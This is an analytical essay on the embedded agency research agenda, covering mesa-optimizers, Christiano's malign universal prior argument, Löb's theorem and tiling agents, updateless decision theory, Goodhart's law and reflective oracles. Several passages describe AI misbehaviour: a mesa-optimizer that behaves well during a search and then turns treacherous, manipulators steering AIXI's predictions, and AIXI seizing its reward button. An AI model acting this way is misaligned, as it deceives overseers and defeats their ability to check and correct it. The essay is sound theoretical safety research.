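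The argument has least to offer on subsystem alignment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* mentions the subproblem and mesa-optimizers but has no method for either. Kosoy and Appel come closest when they discuss hypotheses that an adversary might exploit. They imagine a superintelligent agent in another universe that runs simulations of a dualistic AI's surroundings. The simulations could have much simpler bridge rules than the real world, which would convince the AI that it was inside one. The adversary could then make the simulation diverge from reality at a chosen moment and induce the AI to do something irreversible. This resembles a misaligned subsystem, because a predictor inside the agent's own reasoning serves somebody else's purpose. The physicalist theory removes the advantage of simpler bridge rules, but this defends against only one kind of attack.

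One can still describe subsystem alignment in Kosoy's terms, since a program that nobody can understand is a small piece of the world whose behaviour lies outside the searcher's hypotheses. But planning for the worst doesn't help much. If the searcher knows only the output of the program that must never print a 0, its hypothesis has to include the possibility that the next digit is a 0. The infra-Bayesian searcher will therefore refuse to use that program, and every other program it can't read. This is safe, but the searcher still can't do the task it wanted a program for.

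## The case that the division was drawn in the wrong place

Wentworth and Kosoy both accept the list of problems that Demski and Garrabrant drew up in 2018 and look for what underlies it. One can also doubt the list itself. Some of its entries may have nothing to do with being embedded, something important may be missing, or the list may be accurate but no help in making AI safe.

### An agent outside its world

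We can apply the removal test to embeddedness itself, since a problem that comes from embeddedness should disappear for an agent that isn't embedded. An agent with fixed inputs and outputs and more computing power than its world doesn't face the five-and-ten problem, as Demski pointed out. It also avoids most of the embedded world-models problem, because it can model the whole world.

Subsystem alignment is harder to get rid of. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley, imagined a search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe well. The search first finds programs that follow rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square if it is free. Eventually it finds minimax, which plays out every continuation of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Minimax is itself an optimizer, so the search has produced a mesa-optimizer.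 This example doesn't depend on embeddedness, because the game has clean inputs and outputs and fewer than 6,000 positions, and the computer running the search can be far larger than the game.

But this mesa-optimizer is harmless, because minimax optimizes for winning, which is also what the search selected for. A searcher this powerful could also check a program's move in every position before using the program, or work out the best moves itself and skip the search. An agent that knows its world and can compute everything in it has little reason to rely on programs it doesn't understand.

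AIXI is in a worse position. It is bigger than any world on its list, but it doesn't know which of them is real, so it has to weigh every program that fits its observations. Some of those programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this makes AIXI's list of weighted programs, known as the universal prior or Solomonoff prior, "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is a later restatement. Kosoy and Appel's adversary, who simulates an AI's surroundings from another universe, is an example of the danger. Christiano's argument explains roughly how such manipulators could arise and influence AIXI:

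1. A short program can describe a universe with simple laws, and life may appear there without the program having to mention it.
2. The inhabitants discover how simple their universe is, and suspect that somebody elsewhere is using programs like theirs to make predictions.
3. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they work out which predictions matter most and choose a predictor to simulate.
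4. They arrange for some feature of their own universe to spell out what that predictor's sensors record. A program that runs their universe and reads off this feature then fits every observation until they change the message.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a prediction that might be worth manipulating. People ask a predictor what somebody would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, instead of waiting to find out.

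Whether AIXI would be fooled depends on the lengths of the programs. An honest program needs a description of our universe and a bridge rule that locates the camera. Suppose describing either our universe or the manipulators' takes 200 bits, and locating the camera takes 100. The honest program is then 300 bits long. The manipulators can put their message somewhere easy to describe. If locating the message takes 40 bits and singling out the predictor they want to fool takes 50, their program is 200 + 40 + 50 = 290 bits long. Being 10 bits shorter gives it $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times the weight of the honest program. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

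AIXI's predictions carry a guarantee that doesn't help much here. The error on each prediction is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where *p* is the probability AIXI gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true program is on the list, these errors never total more than that program's length, which is 300 bits in the example. When the manipulators make their false prediction, AIXI gives the truth a probability of about 1 in 1,025, an error of 10 bits. The guarantee allows 30 errors of that size, and they can happen at any time. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one reader pointed out that a hypothesis with goals of its own can wait any length of time before it misleads anyone.

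Five years after he first made the argument, Christiano retold it as a story in the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. The civilization in his story doesn't have to care much about the project. If it goes ahead with a probability of only 1%, the manipulators lose about 7 bits. His critic replied that the inhabitants can't know how anyone reads their universe. Take a small example with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about $10^{38}$, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess the right one because nothing they observe favours one over another.

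Christiano answered that the manipulators don't need to guess, because they can send the message through many channels at once, for example with unprecedented high-energy experiments or star-sized clumps of matter. A randomly chosen way of reading a universe is also very unlikely to pick out one particular camera on Earth, so the honest program has the same difficulty. This seems to me the stronger side of the exchange, but it shows only that the manipulators' program might be shorter than the honest one.

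*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists several things that could stop the manipulators. Life has to evolve fairly early in their universe, because pointing to a very late moment takes extra bits. They have to care a great deal about other universes and have plenty of computing power to spare. They must also reason about rival manipulators, which may be hard because no computer in their universe can calculate the universal prior. Every important moment that passes without interference also counts against them. The post quotes a reply from Wei Dai, who thought they could avoid this last problem by stopping each simulation after interfering and starting again from a fresh copy. The post ends with a guess that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

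A point about embeddedness changed its author's mind. The universal prior doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Its observations might come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so an honest program has to use bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. The manipulators get most of this information without extra bits, because decision-makers are the only observers they want to influence. An embedded reasoner would already know that it was running on some machine, so it would find the honest explanation less surprising. If this is right, the attack succeeds partly because AIXI's theory leaves out embeddedness, which is awkward for the view that subsystem alignment arises only for embedded agents.

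Demski and Garrabrant have a reply, though they didn't write it with AIXI in mind. They argue that subsystem alignment is a problem because thinking has parts. "There is no atomic act of 'thinking'", they write, and an intelligent system has to be made of pieces that are not intelligent. Clean channels and a large memory remove only the first two of their four complications. The fourth is that the agent is made of parts similar to its environment, and in one respect this is true even of AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are models of possible environments, so they can contain anything an environment can, including agents.

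The reply keeps subsystem alignment on the list, but it broadens the meaning of embeddedness. An agent could have parts without being inside the world, as a computer outside the universe would. Of the four subproblems, subsystem alignment depends least on whether the agent is inside the world.

Value specification, which belongs to robust delegation, also remains a problem for an agent with perfect channels and unlimited computing power. AIXI has both and still seizes its reward button, because a perfect reward channel doesn't make the reward represent what the programmers want.

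But it may be a mistake to remove AIXI's limits without also removing the programmers', because in robust delegation the small, embedded agent is the one that hands over its goals. If the programmers could foresee every consequence of every plan, they could choose the plans themselves and would have nothing to delegate. They would still have to decide what they wanted. They would know how they would feel about each outcome, but not whether to trust a feeling that the outcome itself had produced, as with a drug that makes people want only the drug.

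The other half of robust delegation is an agent's trust in its own future self, and that problem does disappear for AIXI, which never changes. Demski and Garrabrant group the two halves because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so building a successor and staying the same over time are much the same task. For a dualistic agent, only the problem of building a successor remains, so the removal test splits robust delegation in two.

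### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group and works on the mathematics of systems made up of humans and AIs (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). In his post *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, he argues that AI safety lacks a good theory of agents that consist of other agents. Companies contain departments and states contain citizens, and it often makes sense to describe both levels as having beliefs and goals. His working test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether treating a group as an agent helps to predict what it does. He accepts that a corporation usually passes this test and that a random crowd doesn't, because the crowd is easier to predict from the behaviour of individuals and the physics of crowds.

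Kulveit wants the whole and its parts to be the same type of mathematical object. The two levels should be able to hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when soldiers, gamblers and moralists each understood some of it and few people suspected that the same mathematics could cover all of it. The closest existing theories he mentions are public choice, which studies how individual interests turn into collective decisions, and active inference, a theory of the brain that represents both goals and perceptions as beliefs.

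Part of this problem also falls under subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent with two parts, one that forms beliefs and one that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first part may be easier than doing its job. They conclude that a design should be "robust to relative scale", meaning it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful.

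Embedded Agency starts with an agent that has a goal and asks how to keep its parts from undermining that goal. Kulveit also asks how the whole comes to have a goal, how that goal should change, and what the whole owes its parts. He thinks some people run a kind of internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their own motives, while he tries to get his to cooperate. He would like a theory precise enough to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He expects such a theory to matter for AI because training may leave a system with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and the system may later help prepare its own training data.

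A reviewer of Kulveit's post had doubts about the hierarchical framing but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. The reviewer offered a small model in which a choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it better than every alternative. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each player's choice can be intentional. For example, the first player may want the results to match but believe that the second will choose tails if the first chooses heads, and heads if the first chooses tails. Flipping then gives an even chance of a match, while the other two options give none.

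Now treat the pair as one agent, with no other player to have beliefs about. Two flips produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time. Whatever values $u$ the pair puts on those results, it gets

$$\tfrac14\,[\,u(HH)+u(HT)+u(TH)+u(TT)\,]\;\le\;\max\{u(HH),u(HT),u(TH),u(TT)\}$$

and it could get the amount on the right by simply choosing the best result. No set of values makes two flips better than every alternative, so the pair has no collective intention although both of its members have one. If both players had chosen heads, the pair could have had one too, since it might value two heads above everything else.

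Another commenter thought that the 2018 list already covers hierarchical agency, because an embedded agent needs a world model that is built from parts and includes the agent itself and other agents. Hierarchical agency would then be a branch of embedded world-models. But a model could predict both coin-flippers perfectly without showing whether the pair as a whole wants anything. I think Kulveit has found a gap in the list, because all four subproblems take the agent's existence for granted.

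It is less clear how much the gap matters for a single AI system. One reader objected that the idea of a mind as a collection of agents, which is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, describes even human minds poorly. Shah had raised a similar doubt about subsystem alignment in his November 2018 newsletter summary of the series. When he writes an issue, he aims only for a good newsletter and hardly thinks about his wider goals, yet he doesn't keep rechecking every word until he sends it. A subgoal may be harmless if it has a time limit or allows only ordinary methods, but then the part that pursues it is not much of an agent.

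The gap matters more for delegation. Kulveit's examples include an AI that has to align itself with a person whose own goals conflict. Demski and Garrabrant mention such inconsistency as a difficulty for the successor, which has to learn what its confused predecessor wants. A theory of how a whole gets its goals from its parts would be at least as relevant to this difficulty as to subsystems, so it wouldn't belong entirely under either heading.

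### Whether there is a theory to find

Even a complete list would be of little use for AI safety if intelligence had no general theory. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned the assumption that it has one in a 2018 post, "Realism about rationality". Shah told AI Impacts that a realist believes in an ideal form of intelligence, perhaps one true learning algorithm, which people could in principle find and turn into code. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson had defended roughly the opposite view, that intelligence is a messy collection of rules of thumb, each suited to its own task. Shah placed himself much closer to Hanson. He called the disagreement very deep and said he had never managed to resolve it.

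The blogger nostalgebraist made a more specific complaint, which Shah discussed in his newsletter. In many ideal theories, including the one behind AIXI, the ideal is a procedure that considers a huge set of methods and favours those that have worked best. But the procedure itself, being uncomputable in AIXI's case, is not in the set. Anyone building a real system must pick one of the feasible methods, and can't work out which from the ideal. One could similarly describe a chess expert as approximating the rule "consult all possible chess players, weighted by past performance". The moves might be much the same, but nobody could learn to play from that description. Nostalgebraist concluded that taking embeddedness seriously would make such theories useless, so nobody could reasonably hope for an embedded version of one.

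Shah agreed with the general argument but thought the conclusion went too far. Bayes' rule is also an ideal, yet people who can consider only a handful of hypotheses make better decisions for knowing it, because they can use it to judge how much a piece of evidence should count. He doubted that the version for reasoners who know every logical consequence of their beliefs adds much to this benefit. So an ideal can be useful when it includes a step that a limited reasoner can copy. By that standard, the useful part of AIXI is its weighting of hypotheses, not its exhaustive list of them.

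Shah's opinion of the subproblems also varied. He was pessimistic about finding "correct" counterfactuals. People disagree about what would happen if a country legalized drugs, for instance, partly because they disagree about whether to imagine public opinion changing as well. Shah suspected that such disputes are about which causal model to use. But he thought decision theory had rough practical solutions, such as learning causal models from data, that don't obviously fail as systems become more capable. He was more worried about a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong, since he saw no good approximate answer. Robust delegation was closest to his own work. He agreed "quite strongly" that a search might produce inner optimizers, which could be catastrophic if nobody checked them.

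So his doubts about ideal theories didn't make him doubt the whole list. In the 2019 interview he gave a 30% to 40% chance that then-current methods would produce human-level AI within two decades. If they did, he thought there was a 60% to 70% chance that the result would be a mesa-optimizer. He didn't expect such a system to divide neatly into an objective and the intelligence that pursues it, any more than a person does. That expectation challenges the headings more seriously than his doubts about a clean theory do. Demski and Garrabrant's survey treats modelling the world, choosing an action and having the right goal as separate steps. If a learned system mixes them in one set of habits, the three steps may still be useful for analysing what it does, but an engineer won't find three components to fix.

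Ngo has since worked on a general theory himself. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists his *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* alongside Kulveit's work. A scale-free theory would describe agents the same way at every size, from the parts of a mind to a country. Ngo has not necessarily changed his view, because one can look for such a theory without believing in a single ideal algorithm.

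Demski and Garrabrant answer the charge of uselessness by comparing their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They work forwards from whatever confuses them, rather than backwards from what a system must do, as an engineer would. They worry that developers who rely on today's basic concepts of agency may not understand what they have built, because those concepts fail when applied to an agent inside its world, rather than that a future AI will cause a disaster by being "bad at counterfactuals". They doubt that ordinary work on more capable systems will clear up the confusion, because evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without any understanding.

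The evolution example also helps Shah's side. If a blind search can produce agents that cope with being embedded, a capable AI doesn't need the theory, and only people who want to trust the AI do. Shah was also less worried than MIRI about those people lacking it. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without further effort from people concerned about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected gradual progress to let researchers notice and correct mistakes. The comparison with science also makes the division hard to test. If the four subproblems don't correspond to particular failures, we couldn't learn from either a safe system or a dangerous one whether they were the right four.

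In 2021 a commenter who was not a researcher read the series in a way that avoids some of these objections. The commenter saw the agenda as a collection of places where our understanding of reasoning breaks down. Embeddedness is a theme they share, and may be a clue to what is wrong, but it is not the agenda's only subject. It would then matter less that AIXI has some of the same problems. The commenter thought the discussion of subsystem alignment showed the practical aim most clearly, which is to replace some of the searching for programs with understanding. The commenter also hoped one deep enough insight might remove many of the obstacles at once. So far neither abstraction nor infra-Bayesianism has done this for the programs that nobody can read.

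## Whether the same obstacles appear under all four headings

If one insight could resolve most of embedded agency, the same obstacles should recur under all four headings. The 2018 series has plenty of evidence on this, because Demski and Garrabrant often relate one subproblem to another. The obstacles that stand out are self-reference, hypothesis spaces that don't contain the truth, counterfactuals and adversaries.

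| Obstacle | Decision theory | Embedded world-models | Robust delegation | Subsystem alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | The five-and-ten problem | Maps that change the world they describe | Trust in a successor that reasons the same way | Limits on what testing can reveal about a program |
| Non-realizability | Plans for situations nobody foresaw | The true world is not among the hypotheses | Bayesian corrections for Goodhart's law | Conditions that change after the search ends |
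| Counterfactuals | Effects of actions the agent won't take | Learning what causes what | Causal Goodhart | Impossible arrangements of the agent's own parts |
| Adversaries | Predictors that choose what to tell the agent | Bookmakers who have thought further ahead | Adversarial Goodhart | Programs that behave well until the search ends |

Demski and Garrabrant set out to emphasize the unity of the subject, so a full table is weaker evidence of a single difficulty than it looks. The entries also differ in kind. Some headings depend on the same theorem, so a way around that theorem would help with each of them. Others rely on the same assumption and all lose their guarantees when it fails, though each may need a different replacement for it. Where two headings only resemble each other, progress on one may not help with the other.

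### Self-reference and Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem makes the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the smaller bill. It also prevents an agent from trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this second difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which keep their properties as they build successors or change themselves.

Their agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. Suppose it could build a successor with the same rule and the same proof system. It would like to argue as follows:

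1. My successor will take an action *b* only if it has a proof that *b* achieves the goal *G*.
2. Whatever our proof system proves is true.
3. So whatever my successor does will achieve the goal.

To use the second line, the agent has to prove the following for every action *b*, where the box again means "it is provable that":

$$\Box(b\to G)\;\to\;(b\to G)$$

By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can also prove *b → G* directly. Suppose the successor must defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one. If the parent could prove that its proof system is right about both wires, it could also prove that cutting red is safe and that cutting blue is safe, before anyone had looked at the bomb. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out, a proof system can prove that it is right about a statement only if it can already prove the statement. A parent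 that could already prove which actions are safe would have little need for a successor.

The parent could use a stronger proof system than its successor. Each system in a series could add the principle that everything the previous system proves is true. A parent with the 100th system can then trust a successor with the 99th, which can trust one with the 98th. After 99 generations, the line reaches an agent with the first system, which can't trust any successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) rules out a cleverer addition, because no consistent extension of a system can in general infer a statement from the fact that the extended system proves it.

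The same paper considers letting the agent act on a proof that a proof exists, but this doesn't help either. The agent might prove that "either this action is safe, or there is a proof that it is safe". Each half would be enough to permit the action, but the agent hasn't proved either one. To conclude that the action is safe, it would again have to know that whatever is provable is true.

An agent could instead trust its successors without grounds, but this leads to the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, there is an endless line of agents, one for each day, and each gets a reward if it or a later agent presses a button. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Monday's agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that somebody will press the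 button after it, and does nothing. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and the agents all believe something false without ever contradicting themselves.

The paradox depends on the line of agents having no end. If there were a last day, that day's agent would have no later agent to rely on and would press the button. The paradox may also disappear if later rewards count for less.

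Decision theory has a similar dilemma between spurious proofs and Troll Bridge. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) traces it to whether an agent accepts or defies a proof about its own action. This only partly resembles the dilemma in delegation, because Löb's theorem produces both spurious proofs and the Troll Bridge failure, but procrastination can occur without it. Researchers have designed agents that use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the agents that consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. These agents avoid Löb's theorem but may still put off pressing the button forever.

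Löb's theorem causes trouble in both the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle, but in different ways. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's code ensures that proving one particular sentence would make it true, so Löb's theorem implies that an unwanted proof of that sentence exists. The Löbian obstacle arises in delegation, where the agent wants a guarantee that every provable sentence about its successor's actions is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

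An agent can also have one problem without the other. A satisficer with the right standard avoids comparing its actions badly but may still face the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent may still compare its actions badly, as the cosmic-ray example showed.

A logic in which Löb's theorem fails would therefore remove an obstacle under both headings, but would not fully solve either problem. It would also be useful well beyond embedded agency. According to "Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents", most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics that become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. "Formalizing the presumption of independence" suggests giving up proof instead, and discusses estimators that reach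 provisional conclusions from incomplete arguments. Such an estimator might reasonably revise its conclusion after learning that a good argument exists, even without being given the argument.

The other two headings involve related theorems. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a rich enough mathematical theory, so an agent's beliefs about mathematics are always incomplete. In subsystem alignment, the Busy Beaver argument relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no computer can answer every question of the form "does this program ever print a 0?" The theorems are closely connected because if a sound proof system could settle all such questions, a computer could answer them by searching through proofs.

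All these proofs use self-reference, but this kinship doesn't make embeddedness the common cause, because Turing's limit applies to dualistic agents too.

### Plans made before the evidence arrives

Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, belongs to embedded world-models, but updateless decision theory (UDT) relies on it too. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009. In the version he reached in 2010, called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once:

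$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;E_p\,[\,u\mid\text{my policy is }\pi\,]$$

Here *u* is the agent's utility and *p* is its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. The agent keeps using *p* to judge policies even after making observations, which is why the theory is called updateless.

Alice's card game with Bob, in which she loses the square of the probability he gives to a high card, shows why this can help. Let *q* be the chance of a high card. If Alice always hides the card, Bob's probability is always *q*, so she loses *q*² dollars. Her other three policies are to show every card, only low ones, or only high ones. Bob can work out the card under all of these, so she loses an average of *q* dollars. In the original game *q* is ½, so the two losses are 25 and 50 cents. Always hiding the card is better for any *q* between 0 and 1, because *q*² is then smaller than *q*. Under UDT,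 Alice therefore hides even a low card.

Now suppose the dealer has added a third kind of card that Alice has never heard of. Her policy has no response to it, and her prior gives her no way to work one out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent can't foresee every situation, because it has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

The early beliefs of an agent with limited time to think can also be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". They would like the agent to benefit from its later thinking, and use a variant of counterfactual mugging to explain how. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads, while the prize on tails is $100. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega first tosses it a few times as a demonstration.

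- If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw, the agent should use that evidence. Paying is worthwhile if 100(1 − *h*) > 10*h*, where *h* is its estimate of the chance of heads, so it should pay when *h* is below 10/11, or about 91%.
- If Omega averages over everything the agent might have done after any demonstration, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay, because the coin is fair on average.

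Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own reasoning in the same way, acting as if it had updated whenever that helps. But it isn't clear what counts as an observation when only the agent's thinking has changed. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* predicts that updateless agents will do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they may be stuck with a bad prior.

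The Bayesian remedies for Goodhart's law also need realizability. A basketball scout who marks a player's 4 points above average down to 2 is assuming that ability and luck have equal variance. If the variance of luck is four times that of ability, and the scout has never considered this possibility, the player is likely to be only 4/5 = 0.8 points better than average. Even after the Bayesian correction, the scout will overestimate such players by 1.2 points on average. Seeing more results doesn't help if every hypothesis the scout considers has the wrong variance for luck.

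Extremal Goodhart makes this worse. If taller players are better under all the scout's hypotheses, and all the players so far were between 5'8" and 7', the records may fit those hypotheses perfectly even if the hypotheses are wrong about someone who is 8'11".

Subsystem alignment needs something similar. Demski and Garrabrant argue that to make sure by testing that a program won't fail when conditions change, the searcher would need an exact model of every relevant part of the future and would have to run it repeatedly during the search.

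These headings therefore share an assumption, but what the agent fails to consider is different in each case. Alice hasn't thought of a situation, the scout has the wrong idea of how a measure relates to a goal, and the searcher doesn't know the conditions in which a program will run. A general way of learning without realizability, which infra-Bayesianism tries to provide, might help with all of them, though each would still need its own argument that the method works. Realizability wouldn't solve everything, because the agent in the five-and-ten problem has an exact model of its world and can still choose wrongly.

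Self-reference is sometimes the reason that realizability fails. In the traffic example, no forecast that sent every driver the same way could come true. Games have the same difficulty because each player tries to predict others who are trying to predict that player. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves this problem for all computable games, using a class of strategies in which players give some probability to one another's actual behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter similarly point out that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can have the truth among its hypotheses, even about its own actions. The oracle removes the paradox, but this agent still has unlimited computing power, so the problem remains for an agent that is too small to model its world.

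### The earlier self as the weaker agent

UDT also turns a question about decisions into one about delegation, because the agent's earlier self chooses a policy for its later self to follow. The earlier self knows less, has had less time to think, and has far more options to compare. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions and might make any of 20 observations. It has 10 possible responses to each observation, so it has 10²⁰ policies, and comparing them all at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years. An agent that waits for the observation has only 10 actions to compare.

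Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, still uses the prior but chooses the response to each observation separately, so it evaluates only 20 × 10 = 200 options. Choosing separately can produce a worse policy, as Demski and colleagues illustrate with two buttons. An agent chooses between red and green, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again after being told that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other turn, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore chooses red, even though choosing green both times would be best. UDT 1.1 avoids this mistake because it compares whole policies.

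In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant argued that the difficulty depends on what the agent will learn. In ordinary models of UDT, the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs from the start and learns only from observation. It never becomes more capable, so it can write down a simple policy for its later selves to look up. An agent with logical uncertainty becomes more capable as it thinks. Its earlier self can't list responses to discoveries it doesn't yet understand, so it has to choose a program that will do the thinking later, which means a weaker agent has to direct a stronger one.

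*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a similar approach, letting an early stage of the reasoner choose a policy for the later one. The early stage's ignorance can be an advantage. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is less capable than the agent, the agent can work out what the predictor must have predicted, treat the contents of the boxes as settled, and take both. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves box B empty. An early stage that hasn't yet worked out the prediction can still see that its policy and the prediction are correlated, and choose to take only box B. But the early stage has no good way of telling what the programs it chooses among will do.

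This link between decision theory and delegation is literal, because an earlier self that directs a more capable later one fits the definition of robust delegation. But the two headings overlap only partly. The earlier and later selves already share a utility function, so Garrabrant's argument doesn't address the problem of specifying what people want. Even with a trustworthy later self, the earlier self still needs correct counterfactuals to identify the best policy.

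Demski and colleagues' results also leave much of the delegation problem open. They prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never has a reason to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its effective behaviour. The proof is easy because the agent settles every response in a single calculation, leaving no later decision to trust. Their main theorem about UDT 1.0 leaves the later self a real choice, but it assumes something like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

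### Counterfactuals and causal Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure that is correlated with the goal, but the goal doesn't change. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Suppose it rains on 10 days out of 30, and someone carries an umbrella on 8 of the rainy days and 2 of the dry ones. It then rains on 80% of the days with an umbrella and 10% of the days without one. If they start carrying the umbrella every day, it will still rain on only a third of days.

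MIRI says that the only way to avoid such mistakes is to get counterfactuals right. An agent that gives its successor a measure to pursue assumes it knows what will happen when the successor optimizes it. Robust delegation therefore depends on solving a problem that is still open in decision theory.

The umbrella mistake is much easier to correct than the five-and-ten problem. The person could toss a coin every morning to decide whether to take the umbrella, and would soon see that taking it makes no difference to the weather. Both options are possible for the person, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem may have to consider an action that its own code makes logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover such cases. A complete theory would handle both problems, but a solution to causal Goodhart could leave the five-and-ten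 problem unsolved.

Decision theory depends on delegation too. Buying a plane ticket is worthwhile only if the buyer later goes to the airport, so an agent needs some trust in its future decisions to evaluate an action now. Researchers may therefore have to work on counterfactuals and self-trust together. The two would still be distinct problems, since an agent could be right to trust its later self and still be wrong about what flying would achieve.

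The links with the other headings are weaker. Demski and Garrabrant say that a learner may fail to identify what causes what if the truth isn't among its hypotheses, but this is the realizability problem again. They also say that counterfactuals are hard partly because an agent consists of parts, and may have to imagine those parts in impossible arrangements. This difficulty would exist even if no part had a goal of its own, so it connects counterfactuals to one of Emmy's complications but hardly at all to the danger that subsystem alignment concerns.

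### Adversaries inside and outside the agent

Some of the adversaries in the 2018 series are outside the agent. Suppose an agent would go left if a reliable predictor told it "you will go left", and right if the predictor told it "you will go right". Either prediction would come true, so the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. The agent can defend itself by choosing its responses in advance, as UDT does.

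A bookmaker can similarly exploit an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance to each of two mathematical statements, and the bookmaker has a proof that exactly one of them is true. The agent will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one for each statement, that pay $1 if their statement is true. It spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1.

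These cases are only analogous to subsystem alignment. In subsystem alignment, the agent's own search has produced the adversary, and neither a good policy for dealing with predictors nor more accurate probabilities for mathematical statements would let the agent determine which program to trust. The malign universal prior is a closer match, because its manipulators are part of AIXI's model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem benign induction and list it under subsystem alignment.

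Delegation and subsystem alignment are the most closely linked. A mesa-optimizer that behaves well only to survive a search is preparing what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Demski and Garrabrant call this "the same story" as adversarial Goodhart, and it is a case of adversarial Goodhart. The searcher uses test results as a proxy for good behaviour, and a program with other goals exploits the proxy, as the cobra breeders exploited the bounty.

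Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large, rich space of programs is bound to contain some adversarial ones, but no theorem shows how often a search would select one. This uncertainty affects both headings equally.

The two headings differ more in their remedies. A successor can be larger than the agent that built it, so it might learn everything that agent wants, but a subsystem has to be smaller than the agent it belongs to. An agent that builds houses may need a part that designs stairs, and that part should care about stairs only as they fit into a house. But if it had to understand everything about the house, the agent would have a second house-builder inside it. Demski and Garrabrant note that the two problems are similar, but conclude that it wouldn't make sense for a subsystem to learn the whole agent's values.

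In a note added to his 2017 post, Garrabrant says that he first called robust delegation "subagent alignment". The change of name didn't move any problems, since the post's examples (corrigibility, value learning and informed oversight) were all still under delegation in 2018. But it does suggest that the difference between an agent's successor and its parts wasn't obvious at first.

Goodhart's law links delegation to all three of the other headings, through different mechanisms. Demski and Garrabrant add that the four mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional Goodhart first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If the mechanisms were one difficulty, dealing with the early ones should give some protection against the later ones, but Demski and Garrabrant warn against counting on this.

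## Whether solving one subproblem solves the others

Several of the subproblems share obstacles, so progress on one might help with others. Since 2015, researchers have proved theorems that solve parts of the embedded world-models problem, so we can check whether those solutions also helped with decision theory, robust delegation or subsystem alignment.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

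Two players who try to predict each other face a circular problem. Suppose each starts with a list of strategies the other might use and works out the best response. Player 1's best response may not be on player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's best response, which may then not be on player 1's list. Adding that one changes player 1's best response again. For each player to have a grain of truth, meaning that the other's actual strategy is on their list, the lists must already contain the best responses of players who use those same lists.

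Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because if two programs simulate each other, neither ever finishes. A device that always predicted programs correctly would lead to a contradiction, since a program could use the device to predict its own output and then output the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction with an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?" The device answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

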